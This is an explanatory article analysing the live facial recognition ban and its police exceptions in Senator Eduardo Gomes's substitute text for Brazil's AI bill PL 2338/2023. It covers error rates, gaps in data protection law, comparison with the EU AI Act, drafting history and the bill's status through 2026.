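# Facial recognition and police exceptions in Eduardo Gomes's substitute for Brazil's AI bill

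## What was Gomes asked to regulate?

PL 2338/2023 is a bill for a general law on artificial intelligence in Brazil. On 10 December 2024 the Senate passed the version by Senator Eduardo Gomes, who, as the bill's rapporteur, studied the proposal for a committee and drafted the text that senators voted on. One part of his text covers real-time remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, as they pass, by comparing their faces or other bodily traits with a database. The text bans this in spaces open to the public, except in four situations where police and courts may use it. The Senate's vote did not make the bill law, and Brazil still had no general AI law in June 2026, as Diário do Nordeste's *Projetos sobre IA ganham força no Congresso* (2026) noted.

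Facial recognition was already common in Brazil while Gomes was drafting. A February 2024 introductory note from the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung (2024), a German political foundation, mentioned phone unlocking, access to public services and policing as everyday uses. It added that how the technology works is often hidden, and that people eager to solve complex problems with it tend to neglect the legal side.

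### How live facial recognition works

A live facial recognition system compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, a set of stored faces such as those of wanted or missing people. Software converts each photograph on the list into a face template, a string of numbers that represents the face's features. Two photographs of the same person should produce more similar templates than photographs of different people.

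Cameras then film a street, a station or a stadium gate. The software finds the faces in the video, makes a template of each and compares it with every template on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the system sends an alert when a score reaches a threshold the operator has set beforehand. An officer looks at the two pictures and, if they seem to show the same person, stops the passer-by and checks their documents. If no score reaches the threshold, the system sends no alert, and the passer-by may never learn that their face was compared.

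*Nota Técnica 4*, written by staff of Brazil's data protection authority (ANPD), distinguishes four tasks that facial recognition and similar software can perform: detection (finding faces in an image), classification (sorting people by attributes such as gender, age or mood), verification and identification. A police watchlist system needs only detection and identification.

A similarity score only measures resemblance, so the system can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an alert that wrongly matches a passer-by to someone on the watchlist. A missed match happens when someone on the list walks past but the score stays under the threshold, perhaps because the light was poor or the stored photograph was old. Lowering the threshold catches more people on the list but also flags more strangers who look like them, and raising it does the reverse.

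Suppose, for illustration, that 50,000 people pass a camera in a day and five of them are on the watchlist. At a low threshold, the system wrongly flags one stranger in 1,000 and recognizes four of the five, so the police get about 54 alerts, 50 of them wrong. At a higher threshold, it wrongly flags one stranger in 10,000 and recognizes three of the five, so they get about eight alerts, five of them wrong. The higher threshold spares 45 strangers a police check but misses one more wanted person. Most alerts are still wrong because almost no one who passes the camera is on the watchlist.

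A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts. If each comparison has a probability *p* of producing a false match and the list holds *N* faces, someone who isn't on the list has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* chance of setting off at least one false alert, assuming the comparisons are independent. This is roughly *Np* when *Np* is small. With *p* at one in a million and 1,000 faces on the list, the chance is about one in 1,000, as in the low-threshold case above. With 10,000 faces it is about one in 100, and the same camera on the same day would produce around 500 false alerts. Legal limits on whom the police may look for therefore also affect how many uninvolved people they will stop.

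Facial recognition may make more errors for some groups than for others. Hogenhout and Wangmo (2025), in *Protecting Persona Biometric Data*, a comparative study of privacy law, point to biases against people of colour, women and nonbinary people. Brazilian critics often draw on a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023), in a note for the digital-rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, cite its finding that products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ were more accurate for white men than for Black people and women. The 2018 study tested how well software guessed a person's gender, which is classification in the ANPD's sense. Its results give a reason to suspect that matching faces against a watchlist is also less accurate for some groups, but the study did not measure this, and the products it tested are now eight years old.

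The officer's check is supposed to catch false positives before they do harm, but how well it works depends on how much the officer trusts the machine. Gomes (2024) showed some awareness of this in his June report. His draft provides that people supervising an AI system should know that they may tend to rely on its output automatically or too much.

### Identification, authentication and searches after the fact

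The June report defines two uses of biometrics separately. Biometric identification is a method of recognising physical, physiological and behavioural characteristics "with the purpose of identifying an individual". Biometric authentication compares an individual's stored biometric data to confirm a user's identity. Authentication checks that a person is who they claim to be, as when a face unlocks a phone. Identification is used to try to establish who someone is without such a claim.

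Someone who is wrongly rejected during authentication usually knows at once and can type a password or show a card instead. A false positive in live identification can affect someone who never agreed to the comparison and who may first learn of it when a police officer approaches them.

One piece of equipment can do both jobs. The ANPD (2025) described how this works in Brazilian football grounds in a technical note on clubs' handling of fans' biometric data. A fan buying a ticket online registers their face, and the club links the template to an identifier such as the fan's taxpayer number, along with the gate and seat. On match day, a camera at the turnstile authenticates the ticket holder as the buyer by comparing their face with the registered one in real time. The system can also check whether an order bars the fan from attending. If the club shares its data with the police before the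 match, they can search for fugitives and missing people among the ticket holders, using the faces that fans registered to get through the gate.

Live identification also differs from a later search, in which an investigator runs a still from recorded video against a database hours or weeks afterward. Both may use the same matching software, but a live system processes everybody who passes and prompts an officer to act within minutes. A later search usually begins with a known incident and one unknown face, and leaves time for other checks. It can still be intrusive, since with enough stored footage investigators could trace someone's movements over weeks. Gomes's ban covers only identification at a distance and "in real time". His June report defines neither phrase, so it does not settle how long police would have to wait before a search no longer counted as live.

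### The gap in the data protection law

According to Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025), whose title gives the wrong year for the bill, Brazilian public security bodies have used facial recognition since 2014 without any regulatory framework. Transparência Brasil is an advocacy group that wants tighter rules, and it issued the statement with other critics of the technology. However, the data protection authority's own account also indicates that no statute regulated this use.

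Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD of 2018 (Law 13.709), classes biometric data as sensitive. Hogenhout and Wangmo observe that one reason for the extra protection is that people cannot replace their face after a leak as they would a password. But article 4 of the LGPD largely exempts data processing whose only purpose is public security, national defence or the investigation and punishment of crimes, leaving those fields to a specific law that Congress has yet to pass. The LGPD therefore restricts the police much less than it restricts a shop or a football club.

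The extent of the LGPD's public security exemption became a practical question in 2023, when the Justice Ministry brought its *Estádio Seguro* ("Safe Stadium") project to the ANPD. The ministry wanted to use facial recognition at football matches, for example to find ticket buyers with outstanding arrest warrants. In its Technical Note 175/2023, the authority concluded that it could still issue opinions and recommendations on data processing for public security. It tied that power to the public interest, due process, the general principles of data protection and the rights of the people whose data the state handles. On this view, an agency may be exempt from most of the LGPD but still have to respect principles such as purpose (using data only for a stated end) and necessity (using no more data than that end requires). According to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Key Takeaways from ANPD's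 Technical Note 175/2023/CGF* (2023), impact assessments for such projects therefore have to consider the LGPD's principles and how they affect each processing activity.

The authority made 23 recommendations to the ministry, then issued a second note in 2024. In that note, it asked for a legal instrument authorising clubs to pass fans' data to security agencies, because the 2023 sports law set no criteria, procedures or limits for doing so. It also wanted the ministry to collect less data, delete it sooner and give fans more information.

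These requests are sensible but not binding. According to the ANPD's later note, a club's own use of facial recognition falls wholly under the LGPD because it arises from a sale to a consumer, and the authority can penalise the club for breaking the rules. But once the club hands the data to the police, the partial exemption can apply, and the authority describes its role there as giving opinions and recommendations. The principles still apply after the transfer, but without most of the means of enforcing them.

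A separate bill, PL 1828/2023, might eventually set dedicated rules for facial recognition by public bodies and operators of essential public services. It would allow facial recognition cameras in stations, train carriages, streets and public buildings but forbid mass surveillance, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (2026), which described the bill in July 2026, before a possible vote in the lower house. The bill has since moved to the Senate, where it was awaiting referral on 1 September 2026, according to its official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2023).

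### Gomes and the path of the bill

Gomes dealt with police use of facial recognition as part of a much broader bill on AI. In September 2021 the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, passed an AI bill that consisted mostly of general principles, and critics complained that it gave people few usable rights and no system of enforcement. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, set up a commission of jurists to prepare a better bill. According to Azevedo and colleagues, its 18 members started on 17 February 2022 and published their draft on 6 December. Pacheco introduced it as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023.

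On 15 August 2023, again at Pacheco's request, the Senate created a temporary committee on AI, the CTIA, with Gomes as rapporteur. He sits for the state of Tocantins and belonged at the time to the Liberal Party (PL). In bill numbers, PL stands for *projeto de lei*. That month, Azevedo and colleagues welcomed Pacheco's bill as an advance, but named facial recognition and public security among the points that needed more debate.

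By mid-2024 the committee had ten bills before it, on subjects including advertising, the images of dead people and doctors' use of AI. Gomes took Pacheco's bill as the base and added parts of the others to create a substitute (*substitutivo*), a full replacement text that a rapporteur proposes for a bill. He published a preliminary version, then the June report, and drafting continued until December. The contributors he thanked in June included ABESE, which represents electronic security companies, and the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, which campaigns against police facial recognition.

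The June draft covered the police because it excluded systems used solely for national defence but not those used for public security. *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, a summary of the approved text by the lower house, the Câmara dos Deputados, likewise lists an exclusion for defence but none for public security. The AI bill would therefore regulate an area that the LGPD mostly does not cover. Gomes did not present it as a policing law, however. He rejected an amendment that would have raised sentences for defamation with synthetic media, arguing that the bill dealt with civil law and that criminal questions did not belong in it for the moment. That description is odd for a bill whose exceptions depend on criminal inquiries, arrests and warrants.

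The CTIA approved his report on 5 December 2024, according to the file of one of the companion bills, *Projeto de Lei n° 3592, de 2023* (Senado Federal, 2023). The news outlet Brasil de Fato (2024) reported nearly 200 amendments and a deal between the party groups that allowed the committee to pass the text without a roll call. The full Senate approved the substitute on 10 December and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025.

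The approved text sorts AI systems by risk, starting with a self-assessment by developers and users before a system goes into service. It prohibits excessive-risk systems, such as autonomous weapons, and allows high-risk systems, such as those that control access to essential services, under stricter duties that include assessing their impact on fundamental rights. Live biometric identification in public spaces is in the prohibited category, and in Gomes's June draft it was the only entry in that category with a list of exceptions.

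## What does the approved text ban, and what does it let police do?

Article 13 of the approved text lists AI systems that nobody in Brazil may develop, deploy or use. Item IV bans live biometric identification, with four exceptions lettered (a) to (d). Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, a briefing for the deputies who now have the bill, prints the article next to the changes the coalition wants.

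The ban leaves out authentication and later searches of recordings, but it isn't limited to any purpose. Read literally, it covers shops as well as the police, and would stop a shop from scanning its customers for known shoplifters even if the police could scan the street outside for the same people. The lawyer Patricia Peck raised this problem at a Senate hearing on an earlier draft whose ban had the same scope. In *Categorização e avaliação de riscos em sistemas de IA*, she asked what would happen to private use in shops, banks, schools and stadiums, given that the exceptions only concern public security and court proceedings.

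The coalition's proposal would delete all four exceptions, but it would also add the words "for public security purposes" to the ban. The ban would then no longer cover the shop, which the coalition presumably does not intend.

Article 13 also requires developers to take measures against prohibited uses of their systems. It is hard to see what those measures would be for live facial recognition, because the same software on the same cameras could be legal for finding an escaped prisoner but illegal for finding a journalist.

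The exceptions don't name the bodies that may rely on them. A later paragraph mentions "the responsible public agent", which implies that a public body must be in charge, but the article doesn't specify whether that means the federal police, the state forces or municipal guards.

### Criminal investigations and trials

Exception (a) lets the authorities use live identification to gather evidence for a criminal inquiry or trial. It is the only exception that expressly requires a judge to authorize the use beforehand, and the judge must give reasons. There must also be reasonable evidence that someone committed or took part in an offence, and no other available way to prove it.

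The offence can't be a minor one. Law 9.099 of 1995 defines minor offences as petty infractions and crimes with a maximum sentence of two years or less. Threatening someone usually counts as minor, but theft, robbery and homicide don't.

Brazil's phone-tapping law (Law 9.296 of 1996) uses nearly the same words for two of these conditions, reasonable evidence and the lack of other means. But that law also limits each order to 15 days, which a judge can renew, and requires the judge to specify how the police will carry out the tap. Exception (a) sets no time limit and doesn't require the judge to specify which cameras the police may use or whose faces they may put on the watchlist. A judge could write such limits into the order but doesn't have to, even though a live face search affects far more uninvolved people than a phone tap does.

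Suppose someone steals a phone from a café table and the owner reports it the next day. The offence qualifies because the Penal Code's maximum sentence for simple theft is above two years. The police would still have to show that they can't prove the theft any other way. A judge who took that condition seriously would rarely agree, since the café has staff and probably a recording.

### Victims, missing people and immediate danger

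Exception (b) covers searches for victims of crime and for missing people, as well as serious and imminent threats to someone's life or physical safety. The exception sets no minimum seriousness for the crime, and a missing person doesn't have to be a crime victim. The police don't have to ask a judge first or notify one afterward.

Searching for a missing child is the easiest use to defend. If a seven-year-old disappears, the police could load a photograph from the parents and start comparing faces at nearby stations within minutes. Waiting for a judge could endanger the child, and a false positive would usually mean that an officer briefly checks on a child with their own family. If the police believe a particular man has taken the child, the wording on victims and missing people doesn't cover a search for him, but the wording on imminent danger probably does.

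Missing adults are a harder case. Law 13.812 of 2019 defines a missing person as anyone whose whereabouts are unknown, whatever the cause. That could include a woman who has left a violent husband without telling him where she went. If he reported her missing, exception (b) would let the police look for her face in every station in the city. The exception has no rule about her wishes or about what the police may tell him if they find her.

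The exception also doesn't limit how long a search can last, so the photograph of someone who has been missing for ten years could stay on the watchlist for all of that time.

### Crimes in progress

Exception (c) covers *flagrante delito*, which means catching someone during a crime or shortly afterwards. Brazilian law lets the police arrest people in that situation without a warrant. The exception applies to crimes punished by more than two years in prison and requires "immediate communication to the judicial authority".

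Facial recognition can't tell that a crime is happening, but once somebody notices one, it can help the police find the suspect again. Suppose an operator in a control room sees an armed robbery in a square. The software searches for the robber's face in live video from other cameras, and officers follow him to a metro station and arrest him. The Code of Criminal Procedure treats a suspect as caught in *flagrante* if the police chase him right after the crime in circumstances that point to his guilt. It sets no fixed time limit, so this pursuit from camera to camera fits the exception.

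If the police lose him overnight and a detective starts a new live search in the morning, the pursuit has probably ended. The detective would then need a judge's authorization under exception (a), unless another exception applied. If the detective searches the previous night's recordings instead, the ban doesn't apply, because the search isn't in real time. The ban probably also doesn't apply if the software follows the man's red jacket from camera to camera, because a jacket isn't a bodily trait.

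Under the Code of Criminal Procedure, a person who commits a continuing offence, such as keeping drugs for sale, is in *flagrante* until the offence ends. Keeping drugs for sale carries a sentence well above two years, so the police could argue that exception (c) lets them look for a suspected dealer for weeks without the judicial authorization that exception (a) requires. A court might reject this as a way to avoid that requirement, but the wording of exception (c) does not rule it out.

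The text also doesn't specify whether the two-year threshold refers to the minimum or the maximum sentence. Simple theft has a minimum sentence of one year and a maximum above two, so a thief running from the café with a stolen phone is covered only if the threshold refers to the maximum. Robbery qualifies either way. Pacheco's original bill specified a *maximum* penalty above two years for the prosecution of crimes, according to the unofficial English copy in AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), a database entry on the bill. I expect most courts to read exception (c) as referring to the maximum too, since that would match the line between minor and other offences in exception (a).

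The duty to notify a judge is also loosely worded. Exception (c) doesn't make clear whether the police must report each use of the system or only the arrests that follow. The first reading is more sensible, because the Constitution already requires the police to report every arrest to a judge immediately. If the notice covered only arrests, it would add nothing to that duty, and no judge would hear about live searches that found nobody.

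### Fugitives, warrants and court orders

Exception (d) covers recapturing escaped defendants, executing arrest warrants and enforcing court-ordered restrictions, however minor the offence. A judge has already ordered the arrest or restriction, but in deciding whether to detain or restrict one person, the judge may never have considered whether police should scan a crowd to find them.

Exception (d) covers arrest warrants in general, so it doesn't require a crime. Brazil's Constitution allows civil imprisonment for people who deliberately and inexcusably fail to pay child support. Under the Code of Civil Procedure, a judge can jail the debtor for one to three months and must suspend the order once the debtor pays. The exception would let police search for such a debtor with live facial recognition, although they would need a judge's prior authorization to use the same cameras to gather evidence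 against a murder suspect. If nobody removes the debtor's face from the watchlist after he pays, the cameras could still flag him.

False matches also increase with the number of warrants. If one comparison in a million produced a false match, checking faces against a watchlist of 100,000 people would wrongly flag nearly one passer-by in ten. The police would have to raise the threshold for a match or use a shorter list, and exception (d) leaves that choice to them.

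Court-ordered restrictions include bans on attending football matches. The 2023 sports law punishes violence at sports events with one to two years in prison. For eligible first offenders, a judge replaces the prison term with a stadium ban of three months to three years. If a court has barred a fan, exception (d) would let the police look for him in the crowd. A club's own ban wouldn't count. At the turnstile, the police may not need the exception, because the ticket check can already pick out barred fans.

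The maximum sentence for basic violence at a match is two years, so the police couldn't use exception (a) or (c) to identify the fan after a fight unless he had also committed a more serious crime. Oddly, they could use live identification to keep him away once he had been convicted.

### What limits apply to all four exceptions?

Paragraph 2 of article 13 sets conditions for every excepted use. The use must be proportionate and "strictly necessary" to serve the public interest, and it must respect due process and judicial control. The principles and rights in the AI bill also apply, as do those in the LGPD where applicable. The paragraph gives special weight to protection against discrimination and to the need for a public agent to review the algorithm's inferences.

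These conditions could matter a lot in court. A defence lawyer could argue that scanning a whole station for one child-support debtor is disproportionate, or that enforcing a stadium ban requires cameras only near the stadium. Someone from a group that a system often misidentifies could invoke the guarantee against discrimination. But these arguments depend on a judge hearing about the scanning, and few of the people scanned will know it happened.

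For exceptions (b) and (d), "judicial control" probably means that courts can examine the use if someone brings a case, not that a judge must approve it in advance. If every use needed advance approval, the express requirement in exception (a) and the notice in exception (c) would be redundant.

The paragraph also doesn't specify when the required human review must take place. Pacheco's bill, in AGORA's copy, required it before the authorities took any action against the identified person, but the approved text drops that condition. An officer could stop a passer-by, compare the two pictures only afterwards, and still claim to have reviewed the match, although the review is most useful before the stop.

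### Do the police have to assess the impact first?

Article 22 of Gomes's June draft required public bodies to carry out an impact assessment before using biometric identification systems. This would make a police force examine a system's error rates and likely effects on different groups before using it. It is less clear what the approved text requires.

Gomes loosened the bill's assessment rules before the committee vote on 5 December. According to the minutes of that meeting, Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), he partly accepted ten amendments in order to remove "excessive" demands for algorithmic impact assessments. He also changed the preliminary self-assessment of risk from a duty to good practice, so under Article 12 of the approved text developers and users "may" carry it out. The full Senate then made only a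 drafting change to Article 44, according to the bill's official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023).

Gomes justified the looser rules by saying they respect and encourage economic freedom. That may be a good reason to reduce paperwork for a small software company, but it has little bearing on a police force. His explanation doesn't make clear whether the changes kept the separate June duty on public bodies.

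Even if it did, the duty might not apply to the excepted uses. The bill attaches its main safeguards to high-risk systems, while the police exceptions are in the article on excessive risk. Coalizão Direitos na Rede calls this a "normative limbo", because the text doesn't assign the exceptions a risk level or specify which governance rules apply to them. Pacheco's bill had listed biometric identification systems as high risk, but the high-risk entry for biometrics in the approved text concerns emotion recognition.

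Article 13 itself doesn't require an assessment before any of the four uses. An assessment duty covering all biometric identification by public bodies would apply to the police whatever the risk category, but if it covered only high-risk systems, the police could argue that it didn't apply to them. The Chamber could remove the doubt with one sentence.

### How does the EU's law compare?

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has a similar structure. Article 5(1)(h), which has applied since February 2025, bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, with exceptions. The conditions for those exceptions are much stricter than Brazil's.

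| | Brazil's approved text | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose use the ban covers | Anyone's | Law enforcement's |
| Victims and missing people | Victims of any crime; any missing person | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; any missing person |
| Threats | Serious and imminent threats to life or physical safety | Specific, substantial and imminent threats to life or physical safety; genuine terrorist threats, present or foreseeable |
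| Suspects | Offences that aren't minor (a); *flagrante* for crimes punished by more than two years (c) | Suspects in 16 listed types of offence, if the maximum sentence is at least four years |
| Warrants and court orders | Any arrest warrant or court-ordered restriction | Only for the same listed offences |
| Role of a judge | Prior authorization in (a); immediate notice in (c); no specific step in (b) or (d) | A judge or independent authority authorizes each use in advance; in urgent cases police must apply within 24 hours |
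| Impact assessment | Not required by article 13 | Required before use |

European police could use live identification to look for the missing child, and in an emergency they could start before a judge had approved. They couldn't use it to find the phone thief, the child-support debtor or the barred fan, because those cases don't involve a listed offence. They might be able to use it to find the armed robber, since armed robbery is on the list, but even during a chase they would need authorization first or have to request it within a day. If the judge refused, they would have to stop at once and delete the data and results.

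The European exceptions are broader in one respect, because a foreseeable terrorist threat can justify live identification, while the danger in Brazil's exception (b) must be imminent. The European ban also does not cover shops and other private users, which must follow the EU's data protection law instead.

Under the EU act, the police can use the technology in these ways only if their member state chooses to allow it and passes detailed national rules, which can be stricter than the EU's. Pacheco's bill similarly required a specific federal law before the police could use the technology. The approved text has no such requirement. A lawyer could still argue that exempting a use from the ban doesn't authorize it, and that the police need another statute to permit the scanning. Police forces that already use these cameras would probably treat the exception as permission.

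## How did the wording change, and what reasons were given?

Gomes made the biggest change to the police provision in his first draft, in April 2024, when he replaced a conditional permission in Pacheco's bill with a ban and a list of exceptions. His later versions mostly adjusted details.

### What Pacheco's bill required

Article 15 of the 2023 bill dealt only with public security. It let the authorities use remote biometric identification continuously in public spaces only if a specific federal law provided for it and a judge authorized it in connection with the prosecution of an individual. Even then, they could use it only to prosecute crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, to look for victims or missing people, or to deal with crimes in progress.

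Requiring a federal law would have worked as a moratorium, because Congress hadn't passed one. Gomes notes in his summary that the bill was to take effect a year after publication. Police forces would have had that year to persuade Congress to legislate, and after that any live system without a law authorizing it would have been illegal. Supporters of the cameras would therefore have had a good reason to accept detailed rules quickly.

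The requirement for a court order was harder to apply. It covered all three purposes, but an officer chasing a robber through a station can't wait for one. The search also had to be connected with a prosecution, and if a teenager leaves home after an argument, there may be no crime to prosecute. Read strictly, the article ruled out many of the searches for missing people that it listed as allowed.

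### What Gomes put in its place

On 24 April 2024 Gomes published a draft whose article 14 banned live identification in public spaces, with exceptions. It was stricter than Pacheco's version for shops and other private users, since the 2023 article didn't mention them, but mostly looser for the police.

Under item VII of article 13 in the June report, the police no longer needed a specific federal law. They needed a judge's prior authorization only to gather evidence for a criminal case. An officer still had to review the software's match, but no longer had to do so before the police acted against the person.

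Gomes also added permitted purposes, including responding to serious and imminent threats to life or safety, and finding fugitives, people with arrest warrants and people under court-ordered restrictions. Pacheco's article could have covered some of these people, such as those wanted for serious crimes, but only if a judge approved the use of the technology as well as the arrest. Gomes's version requires no approval beyond the existing warrant or order.

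Gomes's text was stricter than Pacheco's in two places. Police could use facial recognition to gather evidence only if they had reasonable evidence against someone and no other means of proof was available. The exception for *flagrante delito* covered only crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, whereas the 2023 bill had covered any crime in progress. These limits fit the situations better than a single rule, so the rewrite fixed a real problem, but it could have done so while keeping the requirement for a specific law.

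A smaller change, from "continuous" identification in Pacheco's article to identification "in real time" in Gomes's, may matter in practice. A system that checked every face in a station all day, but with an hour's delay, would fit the older wording better.

The June report also added a requirement, missing from the April draft, that the police immediately notify a judge in *flagrante* cases. That restored a little of the court's role, though only after the search had begun.

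### From June to the Senate vote

Gomes kept revising for another six months. The committee's record of its final meeting, Senado Federal's *Resultado da 24ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024), links to six versions of his report. The file of a companion bill, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 210, de 2024* (2024), dates the later ones to 4 July, 28 November (two versions), 3 December and 5 December. Gomes read a version to the committee on 28 November, and the vote was then postponed from 3 to 5 December.

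The four exceptions survived all of this almost word for word. The text around them changed a little more.

| Version | Place in the text | Change to the police provision |
|---|---|---|
| Pacheco's bill, May 2023 | Art. 15 | Allows police use only with a specific federal law and a judge's authorization, for three purposes |
| Gomes's first draft, 24 April 2024 | Art. 14 | Bans live identification in public spaces, with exceptions; drops the need for a specific law |
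| Gomes's report, June 2024 | Art. 13, VII | Adds immediate notice to a judge in *flagrante* cases |
| Approved text, December 2024 | Art. 13, IV | Extends the ban to developing such systems; gives developers a duty to prevent banned uses; adds a reference to the LGPD; drops the word "maximum" from the *flagrante* exception |

The full Senate did not amend article 13, so the changes in the last row must have been in the text by the committee vote on 5 December.

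The reference to the LGPD is the most useful of them because a second statute would then lend some support to the data protection authority's view that the LGPD's principles bind the police. However, it applies the LGPD's principles and rights only "where applicable", so a police force could dispute when they apply.

Dropping "maximum" created the doubt about which sentence the two-year threshold refers to. If the omission was a mistake, the June wording is good evidence of what senators meant. But a defence lawyer could argue that the committee removed the word deliberately. The Chamber could settle the question by restoring it.

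### Viana's amendment and the high-risk list

Gomes gave a reason for one decision on biometrics, but it concerned the list of high-risk systems, not the ban on live identification in public spaces. Critics could easily mistake it for a defence of the police exceptions.

Pacheco's bill put all biometric identification systems on the high-risk list. Senator Carlos Viana proposed Amendment 3, which would have kept them there only when public authorities used them for criminal investigation and public security. That would have exempted banks and shops, but not the police, from the extra duties. The amendment would also have taken credit scoring off the list.

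Gomes refused the part of the amendment about credit scoring because credit scoring has serious consequences for the people it affects. He partly accepted the part about biometrics, leaving only biometric systems for recognizing emotions on his high-risk list. This removed police facial recognition from the high-risk category, although the amendment would have kept it there.

Gomes argued that the massive use of biometric identification has shown that, as a rule, these systems "do not have the potential to cause significant harm". The Portuguese sentence reads "massive use for has shown", with text missing after "for", where Gomes might have named the use he had in mind.

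The claim is reasonable if he was thinking of unlocking phones and approving bank payments, which people do many times a day and where an error rarely harms them much. But those are examples of authentication, and experience with it is little help in judging what happens when software wrongly picks someone out of a crowd for the police.

The reason is consistent with the ban, since someone can believe that most biometric systems are harmless and that live identification in public spaces is dangerous enough to prohibit. The problem is police uses that are neither harmless nor prohibited, such as live identification under one of the four exceptions and searching recorded video for a face. Removal from the high-risk list arguably left recorded video searches less regulated, because the ban never covered them. Gomes's June version does list other police tools as high-risk, including software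 that searches large sets of data for criminal patterns and behavioural profiles.

Under the June draft, the high-risk classification would have required public bodies to record who used a system, in which case and for what purpose. They would have had to consult the public beforehand if the system might discriminate. The system would also have needed reliability testing and automatic logs that could reveal discriminatory results. These records could have helped a city find out how often its cameras led police to stop the wrong person.

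Two other parts of the June draft partly made up for the loss. Besides the impact assessment, article 22 required public bodies to follow the bill's governance measures when using any biometric system, though the approved text may not have kept either requirement. Article 6 gave people a right to an explanation and to human review if a system produced "relevant legal effects", regardless of its place on the list. A person arrested after a false match would have a good claim to both, and a stronger one than someone whom an officer stopped for five minutes and then released.

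The regulator could also have put police facial recognition back on the high-risk list. Viana's amendment 2 would have removed the regulator's power to update the risk lists, but Gomes rejected the amendment, arguing that the technology changes faster than Congress can legislate. The June criteria for adding a high-risk use included large scale, discriminatory bias and effects on vulnerable groups. A city-wide camera network could meet all three, but before adding it, the regulator would have to analyse the effects of the new rule and let the public take part.

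Gomes never went back on his decision about Viana's amendment. It appears as partly accepted in every version from July to December.

### What Gomes left unexplained

The June report contains no argument for any of the four police exceptions. Gomes wrote at some length about credit scoring, synthetic media and civil liability, and in general terms about balancing rights against innovation. He didn't explain why finding a person wanted on an arrest warrant should justify scanning everyone else, or why Pacheco's requirement for a specific law had been removed.

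The EU's AI Act may have influenced the wording. The European Parliament passed the similarly structured act six weeks before Gomes's April draft, and Gomes said he wanted the bill to fit the international context. But he said this about the bill as a whole and when introducing rules on other subjects, such as general-purpose AI. If the EU act was the model for the police clause, he left out its strictest conditions without explaining why.

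The official summaries of the amendments don't supply the missing information. By the committee vote, Gomes had accepted 27 amendments in full and 58 in part, with number 183 on both lists. The Senate's file lists amendments by number and author but doesn't describe what they would have changed. Senators filed another 45 before the final vote on 10 December, and three parties asked for separate votes on particular ones. None of those amendments changed the police clause.

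### Ribeiro's objection in the Chamber

On 26 November 2025, the bill's rapporteur in the Chamber of Deputies, Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the Progressistas party (PP) in Paraíba, called the Senate's text "too restrictive". According to the statement that Transparência Brasil and other groups issued in reply, he said facial recognition couldn't be restricted because that would affect essential sectors such as public security.

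It is unclear which restriction Ribeiro meant. The approved text already lets police use the cameras, without asking a judge, to look for anyone with an arrest warrant and any missing person. It mainly restricts live searches for suspects who have no warrant against them and weren't caught in the act. Loosening that restriction would mean weakening the safeguards in exception (a). He may instead have meant the ban on private use, which is a fair worry for shops and stadiums but is separate from public security.

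The groups took the opposite view of the same text, arguing that the exceptions cover every current use of facial recognition in Brazilian policing and criminal prosecution. That is probably close to true for watchlists of wanted and missing people, but it leaves out the conditions on searches for suspects. The groups asked Ribeiro to add controls and limits, and said that independent studies, a public consultation and a regulatory impact assessment should come before any public policy based on facial recognition. Their statement cites the clause as item VII, its number in the June draft, but it is item IV in the approved text.

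### Where the bill stands

Ribeiro's report was still unfinished in June 2026. Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, ruled out a vote that week, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta also made the bill's progress conditional on talks with the Senate.

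Those talks matter because, under Brazil's Constitution, a bill that one house amends goes back to the house where it started, in this case the Senate. Senators could then accept or reject the Chamber's changes. If Ribeiro widened the police exceptions, the Senate could restore its own wording, so he has little to gain from changes that senators won't support.

By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Ribeiro was still the rapporteur in late August, when PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) covered his plans during the campaign. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the Chamber has since voted, and neither the ban nor its exceptions are in force.

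### The Justice Ministry's ordinance

In the meantime, the federal Justice Ministry issued Ordinance 961 on information technology in public security on 24 June 2025 (Ministério da Justiça e Segurança Pública, 2025). The ordinance defines the tools used in intelligence work to include AI and "non-intrusive" remote monitoring.

Article 11 of the ordinance prohibits some uses of this technology. *A Portaria MJSP 961/2025 e os limites constitucionais* (2025), an article in the bulletin of the Brazilian criminal law institute IBCCRIM, examines how far those prohibitions bind states and municipalities, especially when they buy AI systems with federal money.

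The question matters because states and cities run much of Brazil's police facial recognition, including a state system in Bahia and a municipal one in São Paulo. A ministry can fairly easily attach conditions to its own grants, but a city that pays for its own cameras can more easily argue that the ordinance doesn't bind it. A later minister could also repeal an ordinance without congressional approval.

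### A separate bill on facial recognition

PL 1828/2023, the separate facial recognition bill, has moved faster than the AI bill. Deputy Rodrigo Gambale proposed it, and Isnaldo Bulhões Jr. rewrote it as rapporteur. The Chamber sent it to the Senate on 31 August 2026.

Câmara dos Deputados described Bulhões's version in July, before the vote, so deputies may have changed it since. That version would allow the cameras in streets, stations and public buildings, and let public bodies and transport companies agree to connect their systems. Users would have to be transparent, keep the data secure and respect fundamental rights. It would also ban mass surveillance, but the ban's effect would depend on how the final text defines that term, since any live system scans everyone who passes.

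The rules on missing people are more precise than those in the AI bill. A search would need a formal request from a relative or a competent authority, last for a fixed period, and be open to audit. The fixed period would fill a gap in exception (b). But a violent husband is a relative, so he could request a search for a wife who had left him. Requiring police to ask an adult they find before telling anyone where she is would help more than an audit afterward.

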